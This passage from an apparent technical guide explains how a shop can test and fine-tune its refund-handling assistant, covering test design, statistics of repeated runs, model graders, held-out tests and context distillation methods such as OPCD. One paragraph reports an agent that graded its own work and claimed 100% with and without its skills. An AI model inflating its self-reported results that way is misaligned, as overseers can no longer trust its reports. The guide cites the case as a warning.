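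Such tests can reveal faults that are not apparent from an average score. Two research models correctly judged the sentiment of 91.5% and 93.9% of film review excerpts containing a negation, but failed on 74% and 30% of simple invented sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." A Microsoft team that already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively found many previously unknown bugs in a CheckList session of about five hours.

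In a user study, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating. Those with a list of abilities to test wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs, and those who also had templates wrote 13.5 and found 6.2. With six people in each condition, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 bugs is too small to rely on, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the list. The five groups could serve as such a list for the shop.

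Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing simple tests doesn't prove that a model is free of a fault. The outputs they tested were also easier to judge, because a sentiment label either stays the same or changes. The shop's assistant can phrase a correct handover in many ways, so its grader has to do more than compare two labels.

### Comparing results before and after the fix

*How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tests on a program before and after a correction and sorts the results into four outcomes. Suppose the shop does this with its ten refund tests. Before the fix, the assistant fails the six tests in the first three groups and passes the other four.

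| Before | After | Outcome | Refund tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fix | 5 |
| Passes | Fails | Regress | 1 |
| Passes | Passes | Preserve | 3 |
| Fails | Fails | Unresolved | 1 |

The score doubles from four passes to eight, but the total doesn't show the regression or the unresolved case. The assistant now sends the question about how long a refund takes to staff, and it still believes the customer who reports a promise by phone. The shop could add the guard "Answer general questions about refunds yourself" and tell the assistant to trust only the order record.

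Long and colleagues use the four outcomes to decide how strongly a model should learn from its own correction. Each test $i$ gets a relevance $p_i$, and the relevances add up to 1. In their experiments, a fixed formula computes the relevance by comparing the text of the code change with the text of the test and its result. Let $r_k$ be the total relevance of the tests with outcome $k$. The effective number of tests is

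$$E=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_n^2}.$$

Four equally relevant tests give $E=4$. If one of the four has 97% of the relevance, $E$ is only 1.06, because the correction then rests on little more than a single test. The estimated share of each outcome is

$$\mu_k=\frac{0.1+E\,r_k}{0.4+E},$$

where the 0.1 keeps an outcome that hasn't occurred yet from getting a share of zero. The method then subtracts regressions from fixes and deducts a penalty for uncertainty:

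$$u=\mu_{\text{fix}}-\mu_{\text{regress}},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_{\text{fix}}+\mu_{\text{regress}}-u^2}{E+1.4}},\qquad w=\max(0,\;u-0.5\,s).$$

The weight $w$ scales the training loss for imitating the corrected program, but not the separate penalty for moving away from the old model.

If all four tests are fixes and equally relevant, $w$ is 0.83. It falls to 0.54 when one test has 97% of the relevance, and to 0.27 when the tests are equally relevant but one of them regresses. For the shop's ten tests, $w$ would be 0.29 if all were equally relevant. Adding ten unrelated tests that passed both times would lower it to 0.14, even though the added tests show no regressions. The method therefore needs relevance scores that give unrelated tests little influence, and comparing words may not produce them.

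Long and colleagues tried the method on three models and four sets of programming tasks. The best result was on the CodeARC benchmark, where DeepSeek Coder 6.7B solved 15.0% of problems before training and 20.4% after one round (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2.8 to 8.0 percentage points). This was the only clear gain among the twelve combinations of model and task set. The two clear losses were both with Gemma 3 4B, which went from 36 solved problems out of 500 to 2 on one set of tasks, and from 31 to 4 on another.

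The experiment compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. The CodeARC gain could have come simply from training on corrections, so it doesn't show that the weights helped. The shop can still use the four outcomes, because it can count them without training anything.

### Why one run of each test isn't enough

A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so each test has a pass rate. Suppose fifty tests each pass 90% of the time, both before and after a fix that changes nothing. If the shop runs every test once per version, each test has a 9% chance of appearing fixed ($0.1\times0.9$) and a 9% chance of appearing broken. On average, the shop would see four or five of each, and it might spend a day trying to explain differences that are due to chance.

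It also can't demand that all fifty tests pass together. If the results are independent, that happens with a probability of

$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005,$$

or in 0.5% of runs. A better rule sets a separate limit for each kind of error, close to zero for false approvals and looser for a clumsy answer about shipping.

A limit close to zero takes many runs to check. Suppose the assistant makes no false approvals in 60 runs. If its true failure rate were $q$, the chance of this would be $(1-q)^{60}$. This is 5% when $q$ is 4.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 5%. With 300 refund conversations a day, a 5% rate would mean 15 false approvals daily. To rule out more than one a day, the shop would need about 900 runs without a failure.

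Comparing two versions takes many runs too. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their pass rates and $\bar p$ the average of the two. The number of runs needed per version is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the usual choices of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For pass rates of 90% and 95%, $n$ is about 435. Both versions together need 870 conversations, or 4,350 model calls at five calls each. That is less than a tenth of the shop's daily traffic, so the shop can run this test for an important rule, though probably not for every change of wording.

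Running both versions on the same inputs can reduce the number of runs needed. If the new version fixes 7% of the cases and breaks 2%, the pass rate rises from 90% to 95%, and about 280 pairs of runs are enough to detect the change. The inputs should also vary. If the shop runs the kettle message 435 times, it learns the pass rate for that message but little about other customers.

Guides for everyday tools recommend much less testing. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*, part of the documentation for the skill format, suggests three runs per request when testing whether a skill loads. A request that needs the skill passes if the skill loads in more than half of those runs. agent-exam's *Trigger evals*, the manual of a tool for testing agents, also recommends at least three, because a skill that loads nine times out of ten can look reliable in a single run. Three runs of such a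 skill would still show no failures 73% of the time, and the shop would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. A few runs can catch a description that rarely works, but they can't establish that a refund rule is safe.

### Choosing a grader

Someone or something has to grade the replies from hundreds of runs. A program is the cheapest grader and grades the same reply the same way every time. It works well for checking facts that the product records, such as whether the assistant handed the request to staff, but badly for judging meaning. For example, a program that fails every reply containing "approved" would reject "Staff approved your refund yesterday" when that is true, and accept "You will have your money back tomorrow" when nobody has decided on the refund.

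People can judge meaning, but grading 870 replies at one minute each would take 14.5 hours. A model can grade them in minutes, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a model grader catches 90% of false approvals and also rejects 5% of good replies. If 20 of 1,000 replies contain a false approval, the grader rejects 18 of those and 49 good ones, so only 27% of its rejections are correct. As a fix improves and fewer replies contain false approvals, false alarms make up a larger share of the rejections.

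The shop can correct the overall rate if people first grade a sample. With a catch rate $a$, a false alarm rate $b$ and a reported failure rate $f$, the true failure rate is

$$q=\frac{f-b}{a-b}.$$

In the example, $f$ is 6.7%, and $(0.067-0.05)/(0.9-0.05)$ gives the true rate of 2%. This corrects only the overall rate, so staff still have to read the rejected replies to find the 18 real failures among them.

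*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that uses people's judgements to choose graders for model outputs. A model proposes criteria, which the user can change, and writes several graders for each, either as code or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, the tool keeps the grader that agrees best with those marks.

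The test covered two tasks, with 16 marked outputs each. For product descriptions, the chosen graders caught 73% of the bad outputs and rejected 39% of the good ones. An automatic method without human input used more than twice as many graders and caught 49% of the bad outputs, while also rejecting 39% of the good ones. For summaries of medical calls, both methods caught only a third of the bad outputs. If the shop's grader also caught only a third, 60 passes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%.

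### Criteria that change during grading

When nine practitioners tried EvalGen, five changed their criteria as they read more outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The task was to extract well-known names from tweets, and two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw kinds of errors they hadn't anticipated. One participant twice marked an output as bad without thinking it was, only to be consistent with earlier marks.

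People can also mean different things by the same criterion. Participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one didn't want "#Nike" in a tweet to produce "Nike" in the list at all, while another wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. Both received the same program, which searched for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. More marks from the first participant wouldn't have helped, because every candidate program was based on the same misunderstanding.

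The study was small, its sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and the participants used models from 2023. But the drift comes from the graders' own ideas of a good output, so a better model wouldn't remove it. The shop's employee may start with the rule "never approve a refund" and realize only at the eighth test that a reply can still report a refund that staff approved.

If the employee relaxes a criterion between grading the old replies and grading the new ones, some of the apparent fixes will come from the change in her standard. The shop should keep every reply and regrade both sets whenever a criterion changes. agent-exam has a command that applies new criteria to stored outputs without running the agent again.

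Newer models are still unreliable graders in some settings. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro often preferred the answer that still contained the error. BuidlGuidl, a group of developers, reports in an informal post, *Evaluating agent skills*, that it let an agent grade its own work to save time. The agent reported 100% both with and without the skills. One task scored 10 out of 10 without its skill, up from 0 in the previous round. The self-graded round had only 24 runs, but a separate grader takes little extra effort and should judge the reply without seeing how the assistant arrived at it.

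Agent Skills also advises looking for checks that always pass, always fail or can't be verified from the output. A check that passes both with and without the refund rule can still catch a regression, but it isn't evidence that the rule works.

### Deciding whether the skill or its test is wrong

When a test fails, the shop may rewrite the skill even though the test is at fault. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by using the environment's separate report of whether the agent completed its task. Each skill can have its own test, a list of weighted criteria such as required steps and forbidden actions. A run passes the test if it meets criteria worth at least 70% of the total weight and breaks no mandatory ones.

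| Skill's test | Task | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The test is too lax or incomplete |
| Fails | Succeeds | The test is too strict |
| Fails | Fails | The skill's procedure may need repair |
| Passes | Succeeds | None |

Suppose the refund skill's test requires every reply to say when staff will answer. If staff have already approved the refund, the assistant can help the customer without giving a reply time, but its reply will still fail the test. The shop should then relax the test rather than change the skill.

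A model proposes the revised test, and the system checks it against stored runs. Compared with the old test, the revised one must not disagree with the task results more often, reject a larger share of successful runs, or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects).

An example shows why one measure isn't enough. The shop has stored 12 successful and 8 failed conversations. The old test wrongly rejects 3 successes and wrongly accepts 2 failures. A looser test rejects no successes but accepts 5 failures. Both tests misjudge 5 of the 20 conversations, but the looser test's balanced accuracy is 69%, compared with 75% for the old one, so the system refuses the revision.

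Ma and colleagues tried the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. Without the check on stored runs, the system adopted 46 revisions, of which 9 did worse than the old version on at least one measure. With the check, it adopted 10, none of which did worse on any measure. The agent completed 95.3% of its tasks with the check and 75.0% without it. The agent's weights were also changing during training, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the revisions alone. With the weights held at their end-of-training values, the agent completed 89.0% of tasks with the original skills and 95.3% with the final collection, which also included new skills.

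The rule depends on a reliable report of whether the task succeeded. ALFWorld supplies one automatically, but the shop doesn't know at the end of a conversation whether the assistant handled it properly. Staff would have to check later. If the shop used a model's opinion instead, a disagreement could just as well mean that the model was wrong. Even a reliable result covers the whole conversation, so it can't prove that the refund skill caused a failure. Ma and colleagues use the table to decide what to examine first.

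### Skill-creator

Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing and testing other skills, makes several of these ideas available to people who don't program. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes the testing functions added in March 2026. The skill's author supplies test requests and describes what a good result looks like. Separate agents then run the tests in parallel, each with a fresh input. If one agent ran them all in a single conversation, its answer to the first refund request could influence its answer to the second.

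Another agent compares outputs from two versions of a skill, or from runs with and without the skill, without knowing which is which, so it can't favour the new version for being new. It may still favour better style, so a polite false approval could beat a blunt handover. The shop should keep an exact check for approvals and use the blind comparison only for replies that pass it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, skill-creator in Claude Code and Cowork, the company's products for agent work, also runs each request without the skill and reports pass rates, time and tokens for both. In the ordinary chat product, it works through the requests one at a time. Running the tests without the skill shows whether the skill is still needed. If a new model no longer approves refunds on its own without the skill, the rule may be unnecessary, although the shop would want many more than a handful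 of runs before deleting it. Whatever the model, the skill will still need steps that only the shop can know, such as which department handles refunds.

Skill-creator can also test a skill's description on sample requests and suggest changes to make the skill load more reliably when it's needed and less often when it isn't. Anthropic, which makes the tool, reports that this improved loading for 5 of its 6 public document skills, but doesn't say by how much or on how many requests. If each description were equally likely to get better or worse, at least 5 of 6 would improve 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

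### Fitting the fix to the tests

If the shop changes the rule each time a test fails, the rule may eventually fit those tests and little else. For example, if the kettle message keeps failing, someone might add "Pass complaints about kettles to staff." The test would pass, but the next customer who wants a refund for a toaster would get a false approval. GEPA's prompt for the command-line agent similarly filled up with file paths and expected strings.

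The usual protection is to hold some tests back. Agent Skills recommends testing a skill's description on about 20 requests, half of which should load the skill and half of which shouldn't. The skill's author revises the description using failures on 60% of the requests, keeps the other 40% out of the revisions, and then picks the version that did best on those held-out requests. Skill-creator automates this procedure. Agent Skills also advises looking for the general category that failed requests belong to, rather than copying their words into the description.

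The shop should keep all wordings of the same situation on the same side of the split. If it revises its rule using one wording of the kettle complaint and holds back another for testing, the test is nearly a copy of the request used for the revision.

Microsoft's *SkillOpt* uses held-back tests more strictly, adopting a change to a skill only if the new version scores higher on them than the current one. But repeatedly using the same tests to choose between versions fits the skill to those tests. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, almost all of SkillOpt's gain disappeared on new problems.

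With few tests, this happens quickly. Forty percent of 20 requests is 8. Suppose the author tries five descriptions, each of which handles any request correctly 80% of the time. A single description gets all 8 right with a probability of 17%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1-(1-0.8^8)^5\approx0.60.$$

The author would then probably pick a description that scored perfectly but has a true pass rate of 80%. Agent Skills therefore also suggests a final check with 5 to 10 new requests that weren't used to write or choose the description. Ten requests can reveal a large drop, but they are too few to distinguish a pass rate of 95% from one of 90%.

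New tests should come from someone other than the rule's author. agent-exam points out that twenty requests by one person tend to look alike, and recommends using real conversations first, then requests from a second author, then variants from a model. If the shop's staff review 30 randomly chosen refund conversations a day, they can save some as tests. Keeping these in the shop's own ordinary files also guards against events like the shutdown of OpenAI's Evals platform. Once a held-back test has led to a change in the rule, it can no longer show how the rule handles unfamiliar requests. The shop should move that test to the working set and replace it with a conversation the rule's author hasn't seen.

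## Training an instruction into the weights

Suppose the refund rule has passed its held-back tests and nobody has needed to change it for months. The shop could fine-tune the assistant to pass refund requests to staff without the rule in its prompt. The shop could train it on the employees' corrected examples, by imitation or DPO, or use context distillation, in which the assistant with the rule in its prompt is the teacher and the same assistant without the rule is the student.

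Context distillation needs only customers' messages, because the teacher writes the replies, so the shop can draw on its 10,000 conversations a day, whereas each corrected example needs an employee's edit, and the shop may collect only 20 of those a day. Having the teacher write the replies keeps employees' hasty wording out of the training data. The student also learns from these replies where the rule doesn't matter. If the teacher answers "Do you ship to Norway?" just as it would without the rule, the student learns not to change that answer.

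However, the student copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher follows the rule in 95% of refund conversations, a student that imitates it perfectly will also follow it 95% of the time. If the rule makes the teacher send harmless questions to staff, the student will learn to send them too. The shop should therefore fix the rule's wording while it is still in the prompt.

### Following a text and imitating it

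Fine-tuning the assistant on the text of the rule has a different effect from putting the rule in its prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. If a model's prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If the model is instead fine-tuned on that list, it learns to predict texts that look like the list, but it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Similarly, fine-tuning on "Never tell a customer that a refund is approved" would make the assistant more likely to write that sentence, but not necessarily to obey it.

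Their alternative, which they named context distillation, compares probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two are equal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, which stays fixed, and $\pi$ the model in training. For a fixed prompt $C$ and ordinary text $X$ from a large collection, Askell and colleagues minimised

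$$L=D\bigl(\pi_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,\pi(X)\bigr).$$

Askell and colleagues' prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. At 4,600 words, it took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that their models could read at once. After distillation, the models wrote about as little toxic text without the prompt as the prompted models did. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation had reduced quality somewhat.

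### Choosing the training inputs

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) turned this into a general method for training on instructions. The developer chooses a set of inputs and what to add to each one for the teacher and for the student. If the teacher reasons before it answers, the developer removes the reasoning from its output, so the student learns to give the final answer directly.

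In one experiment, the teacher's prompt included a description of the task with two good and two bad examples, while the student's prompt contained only the input. Training raised the student's score for matching reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions. The teacher read 11.1 times as many tokens per answer as the student.

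A second experiment is more relevant to the scope of a correction. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform a different task depending on the index number, such as "[0]", placed before a text. They then reassigned the numbers and trained the model again. They tested it with the number for the text's task and with a wrong number. With a wrong number, a low score is desirable because the model should be attempting a different task.

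| Training inputs for each number | Score with the right number | Score with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from that number's task only | 68% | 61% |
| Texts from all tasks, mixed | 70% | 16% |

With separate texts, the model had mostly learned to recognise the kind of text and ignore the number. The right-number score alone would not have shown this. The shop could make the same mistake if it trained only on refund conversations. The student might learn to pass on every message that mentions an order, because every such message in training was a refund request. The training inputs should also include messages about lost parcels, exchanges and how long refunds take, with the rule in the teacher's prompt each time.

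The experiment also suggests that a later round of training can replace an earlier instruction. The shop will need to do this if it ever lets the assistant approve small refunds.

Snell and colleagues also tested explanations of why an answer was right or wrong. Across ten tasks, the more an explanation in the prompt helped the teacher, the more the student gained from training on it (a correlation of 0.75). Before training on an employee's comment about staff approval, the shop can check whether adding the comment to the prompt improves the replies. If it doesn't, training on it is unlikely to help.

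A teacher with a hundred rules in its prompt is likely to break some of them. *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* (2026) therefore splits a long context into separate units. A model writes practice requests from different combinations of units, and a filter determines which units apply to each request. The teacher's prompt includes only those units. For a refund request, it would include the refund rule and perhaps the one about reply times. The student still learns all the rules because the practice requests together cover every one.

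### Prompt Baking and partial strength

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, applied context distillation to many kinds of prompts and trained an adapter instead of changing the original weights. The prompted model writes a reply $y$ to an input $x$. At each token, training then compares the two models' probabilities:

$$L_{\text{bake}}=\sum_t D\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

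where $c$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. This tells the student more than the text of the reply would. If the teacher nearly chose another word, the student learns that too.

"Prompt Baking" reports that training often took as little as five minutes. A model with worked examples of reasoning trained into its weights scored, without a prompt, within 1.4% of the prompted original on all six benchmarks tested. For simple instructions, such as always being sad, the trained model came within 8% of the prompted original. In long conversations, where a model tends to drift away from its prompt, the trained models stayed nearly constant.

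Facts transferred less completely. The model at first answered 5% of 20 questions about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder correctly. It answered 80% correctly with both news items in the prompt, and 77.5% after training on one and then the other. With only the news of the arrest, it answered 65% correctly when the item was in the prompt and 55% after training on it. This is another reason for the shop to keep its reply times in a file and train only the rule of conduct into the weights.

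Bhargava and colleagues could also stop training early, which they call half-baking. A model half trained to be sad wrote moderately sad text, and the text became steadily sadder as training went on. A shop that finds its assistant slightly too formal could use this to adjust the tone. Half-baking makes less sense for a prohibition, because an assistant that has half learned the refund rule may still give false approvals, only less often. In preliminary tests, half-baking facts sometimes led models to invent related information.

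### Letting the student write the replies

In Prompt Baking, the teacher writes every training reply, but after training the student has to continue from its own words. If it begins a reply with "Your refund request has been", it may be in a situation that training never covered, because the teacher never started that way.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by letting the student write. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model being trained has itself produced. The procedure, which the Microsoft Research team calls OPCD, repeats five steps:

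1. The program picks an input $x$, such as a customer's message, and the instruction $c$.
2. The student writes a complete reply $y$ to $x$ without seeing $c$.
3. The teacher reads $c$, $x$ and the student's reply. At each position in the reply, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The program calculates the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the teacher's at each position and averages over the reply.
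5. It changes the student's weights slightly to reduce this average.

The formula for the loss is

$$L_{\text{OPCD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and the replies that the student writes. Nobody has to rate the replies, and every token provides a training signal. The cost model described earlier gives only one number for a whole reply.

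Suppose the student has written "Your refund request has been" and only two continuations are possible. The student gives "approved" a probability of 0.6 and "passed on" 0.4. The teacher, which has read the rule, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.05}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.95}\approx1.14\text{ nats}.$$

After some training, the student gives "approved" a probability of 0.1 and the alternative 0.9, and the divergence has fallen to 0.02. The divergence reaches zero only if the student matches the teacher's probability of 0.05 for "approved", so training would preserve the teacher's remaining 5% of false approvals.

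OPCD puts the student's distribution first in the KL divergence (reverse KL), while Prompt Baking puts the teacher's first (forward KL). The order matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. In the following example, the teacher is equally likely to use either of two wordings to pass on a request, and it almost never approves. Student A nearly always uses the same one of those wordings, while Student B uses both but often approves.

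| | "I have passed your request on" | "Our staff will look at it" | "Your refund is approved" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

B has the lower forward KL because it covers everything the teacher might write, while A has the lower reverse KL because it rarely writes what the teacher avoids. A shop that wants to prevent false approvals would also choose A, but the forward KL would better suit a shop that cares more about varied wording.

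Ye and colleagues calculate the divergence over only the student's 256 most likely tokens. Their system-prompt experiments ran for 50 steps with 128 inputs each, or 6,400 replies in total. The shop has more conversations than that in a day. But to use this method, it needs a model whose weights it can change and whose token probabilities it can read, and not every supplier offers both.

The teacher should stay fixed during training. When Ye and colleagues used the student's changing weights as the teacher, accuracy on medical questions was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a fixed teacher. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, accuracy was 18.8% with the changing teacher and 53.9% with the fixed one.

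### Results for system prompts

Ye and colleagues distilled one system prompt for medical questions and another for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful. They tested each on 500 questions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers. The off-policy method trains on the teacher's replies with the forward KL.

| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt | Off-policy training, no prompt | OPCD, no prompt |
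|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

OPCD did better than off-policy training in five of the six rows, but several of the gaps are small for a test of 500 questions. Every trained student also did better than its teacher, which is more surprising because a method that only copies the teacher should at best equal it.

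Ye and colleagues explain that the student practised on training questions that the original model never saw. The teacher provides only its own answers to these questions, which may be wrong, but the student may still learn what the questions look like and how to present an answer. The second Llama row for safety supports this. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 30.7% without a prompt probably means that many replies contained no usable answer. The prompt specifies a fixed answer format, and a student that always used that format would score much higher without getting better at judging whether text is hateful.

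Ye and colleagues' choice of scores also favours the students. They saved the model every two steps and reported the average of the three versions that scored highest on the test. They made no such selection for the prompted model.

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case further. Wang and colleagues trained on the same two tasks, but they optimised the system prompts for each model and averaged the last three saved versions instead of the best three. The original model with its prompt (the teacher) scored higher than the unprompted student in seven of eight combinations of model and task. In all six combinations that both studies tested, Wang and colleagues' teacher scored higher than Ye and colleagues', but their student scored higher in only one, by 0.4 points. So the prompted model's score doesn't reliably predict the student's, and the shop shouldn't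 expect training to improve on a good prompt.

Tests on other tasks are more encouraging for OPCD. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on lessons from Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. They then tested it on IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows checkable instructions. The original model scored 67.3%, the off-policy student 65.1% and the on-policy student 67.1%. With a larger model trained on lessons about mathematics, all three scores were within half a point. They also trained a student on the safety prompt and tested it on medical questions, where OPCD stayed near the original score and about 4 points above off-policy training. Side effects on other abilities and on safety can extend well beyond what these tests measure.

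None of these tests closely resembles the refund rule. The medical prompt is mainly an instruction to give careful, well-reasoned answers, and it applies to every test question. The refund rule forbids something, applies to 3% of conversations and has exceptions. A multiple-choice score can't show whether a student itself answers a question about reply times, or whether it still obeys the rule in the fifth reply after a customer has complained twice. It also reveals little about rare failures. An accuracy of 77% may be a good result on medical questions, but the shop would hardly accept a refund rule that fails 23% of the time. The shop has to run its own five groups of tests on the trained model.

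### Putting the instruction back

Leaving the rule in the system prompt after training can reduce performance. Wang and colleagues found that putting the original text back made the trained model worse in 8 of 14 configurations of model and task, even though it had learned from exactly that text.

This can happen because the training loss compares only the student's unprompted replies with the teacher's, so it doesn't control what the student does when the instruction is back in its prompt. A prompt that worked well with the old weights may work badly with the new ones. For example, a refund assistant that has learned to pass on refund requests might start passing on questions about reply times too if its prompt also contains the rule.

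Wang and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps the prompted student close to the unprompted one:

$$L=L_{\text{OPCD}}+\beta\,D\bigl(\operatorname{sg}[\pi(\cdot\mid x)]\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid c,x)\bigr).$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the unprompted probabilities as fixed in this term, so the term can move the prompted replies towards the unprompted ones, but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues call the method no-context anchoring and set $\beta$ to 0.5 in most experiments. It adds one pass through the model per training step.

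Suppose a customer asks how long a refund takes. The trained student without the rule gives a 0.9 probability to answering and 0.1 to involving staff. With the rule back in the prompt, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The anchoring term is then

$$0.5\left(0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.3}\right)\approx0.058.$$

If the prompted probabilities move to 0.88 and 0.12, the term falls to about 0.001.

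The next table gives the percentage of correct answers or games won by students trained with and without anchoring. In the two games, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger Qwen model.

| Student and task | Plain, no prompt | Plain, prompt back | Anchored, no prompt | Anchored, prompt back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 77.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 74.8 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
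| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 58.9 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 |

In the second row, anchoring removed a loss of 9.5 points while barely lowering the unprompted score. But in the last row, the student hadn't fully learned the instruction and still benefited from reading it. Anchoring removed that benefit, and the prompted student's win rate fell by 16.4 points.

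Wang and colleagues also measure harm, the share of cases correct without the prompt that become wrong with it. Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of 14 configurations, by 7.2 points on average over all 14. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. The measure is less informative for games, because the model played each one only once under each condition and chose its moves partly at random. When a 4-billion-weight Qwen model taught itself Frozen Lake, the harm was 41.2%. But it won only 52.6% of games with the prompt, so if the two attempts at each game had been unrelated, 47.4% of its wins without the prompt would have become losses. The drop in its win rate, from 63.8% without the prompt to 52.6% with it, is better evidence that the prompt did damage. Each configuration had only one training run.

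Prompt Baking had found the opposite, that putting the prompt back often improved the trained model. On a set of mathematics problems, the trained model with its prompt restored scored 1.4% above the figure Meta had published for the original model with the same examples in its prompt. Bhargava and colleagues trained an adapter on the teacher's replies, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights on the student's own. The two studies also used different prompts and models, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The shop therefore has to test whether putting the prompt back improves its own model.

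The shop can run its tests on the trained assistant with and without the rule in the prompt. If the rule lowers the score, the shop should remove it when deploying the new weights and check for copies elsewhere, such as in the refund skill. If the rule raises the score, the training is probably incomplete, and the shop can continue training or keep the rule in the prompt.

The shop should also version the weights and the prompt together. If it goes back to the old weights after a fault but forgets to restore the rule to the prompt, the assistant has the rule in neither place. If it then gave false approvals in two thirds of such conversations, as assumed earlier, there would be 200 a day, or about eight an hour, until someone noticed.

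If the shop trains in "never approve refunds" and later writes "you may approve refunds up to 20 euros" in the prompt, the two instructions conflict. Bhargava and colleagues report that baked models still respond to new prompts, but Wang and colleagues tested anchoring by restoring the original instruction, not by adding one that contradicts it. The shop should test the new line on the trained model before relying on it.

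### Repeating the cycle

New corrections will arrive after the first training run. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeat the whole process in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. The model plays a set of games, and a copy of it writes down general lessons from the records. OPCD then trains the lessons into the weights, and the improved model plays again. The lessons come only from the game's text feedback, such as a message that a move hit a wall, without any score or human label.

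The loop gets around a limit on how much adding lessons to a prompt can help. The more lessons the model had in its prompt, the more games it won, but the improvement levelled off as the prompt filled up. After training, it could start again with an empty prompt and a higher success rate. In the shop, staff could train the settled rules into the model every few months and use the freed prompt space for new ones.

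The training can use stored conversations, so it doesn't need live customers. Dong and colleagues cut each stored game at every point where the model had to move, and had the student write only the next move. A support conversation with five assistant replies would likewise give five training inputs. The student's new reply never reaches the customer, so a mistake in training can't harm them.

Writing lessons first turned out to matter. The table gives the percentage of Sokoban games that a 4-billion-weight model won in the first round.

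| Material | In the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Raw records of games | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Lessons from those records | 18.2 | 21.4 |

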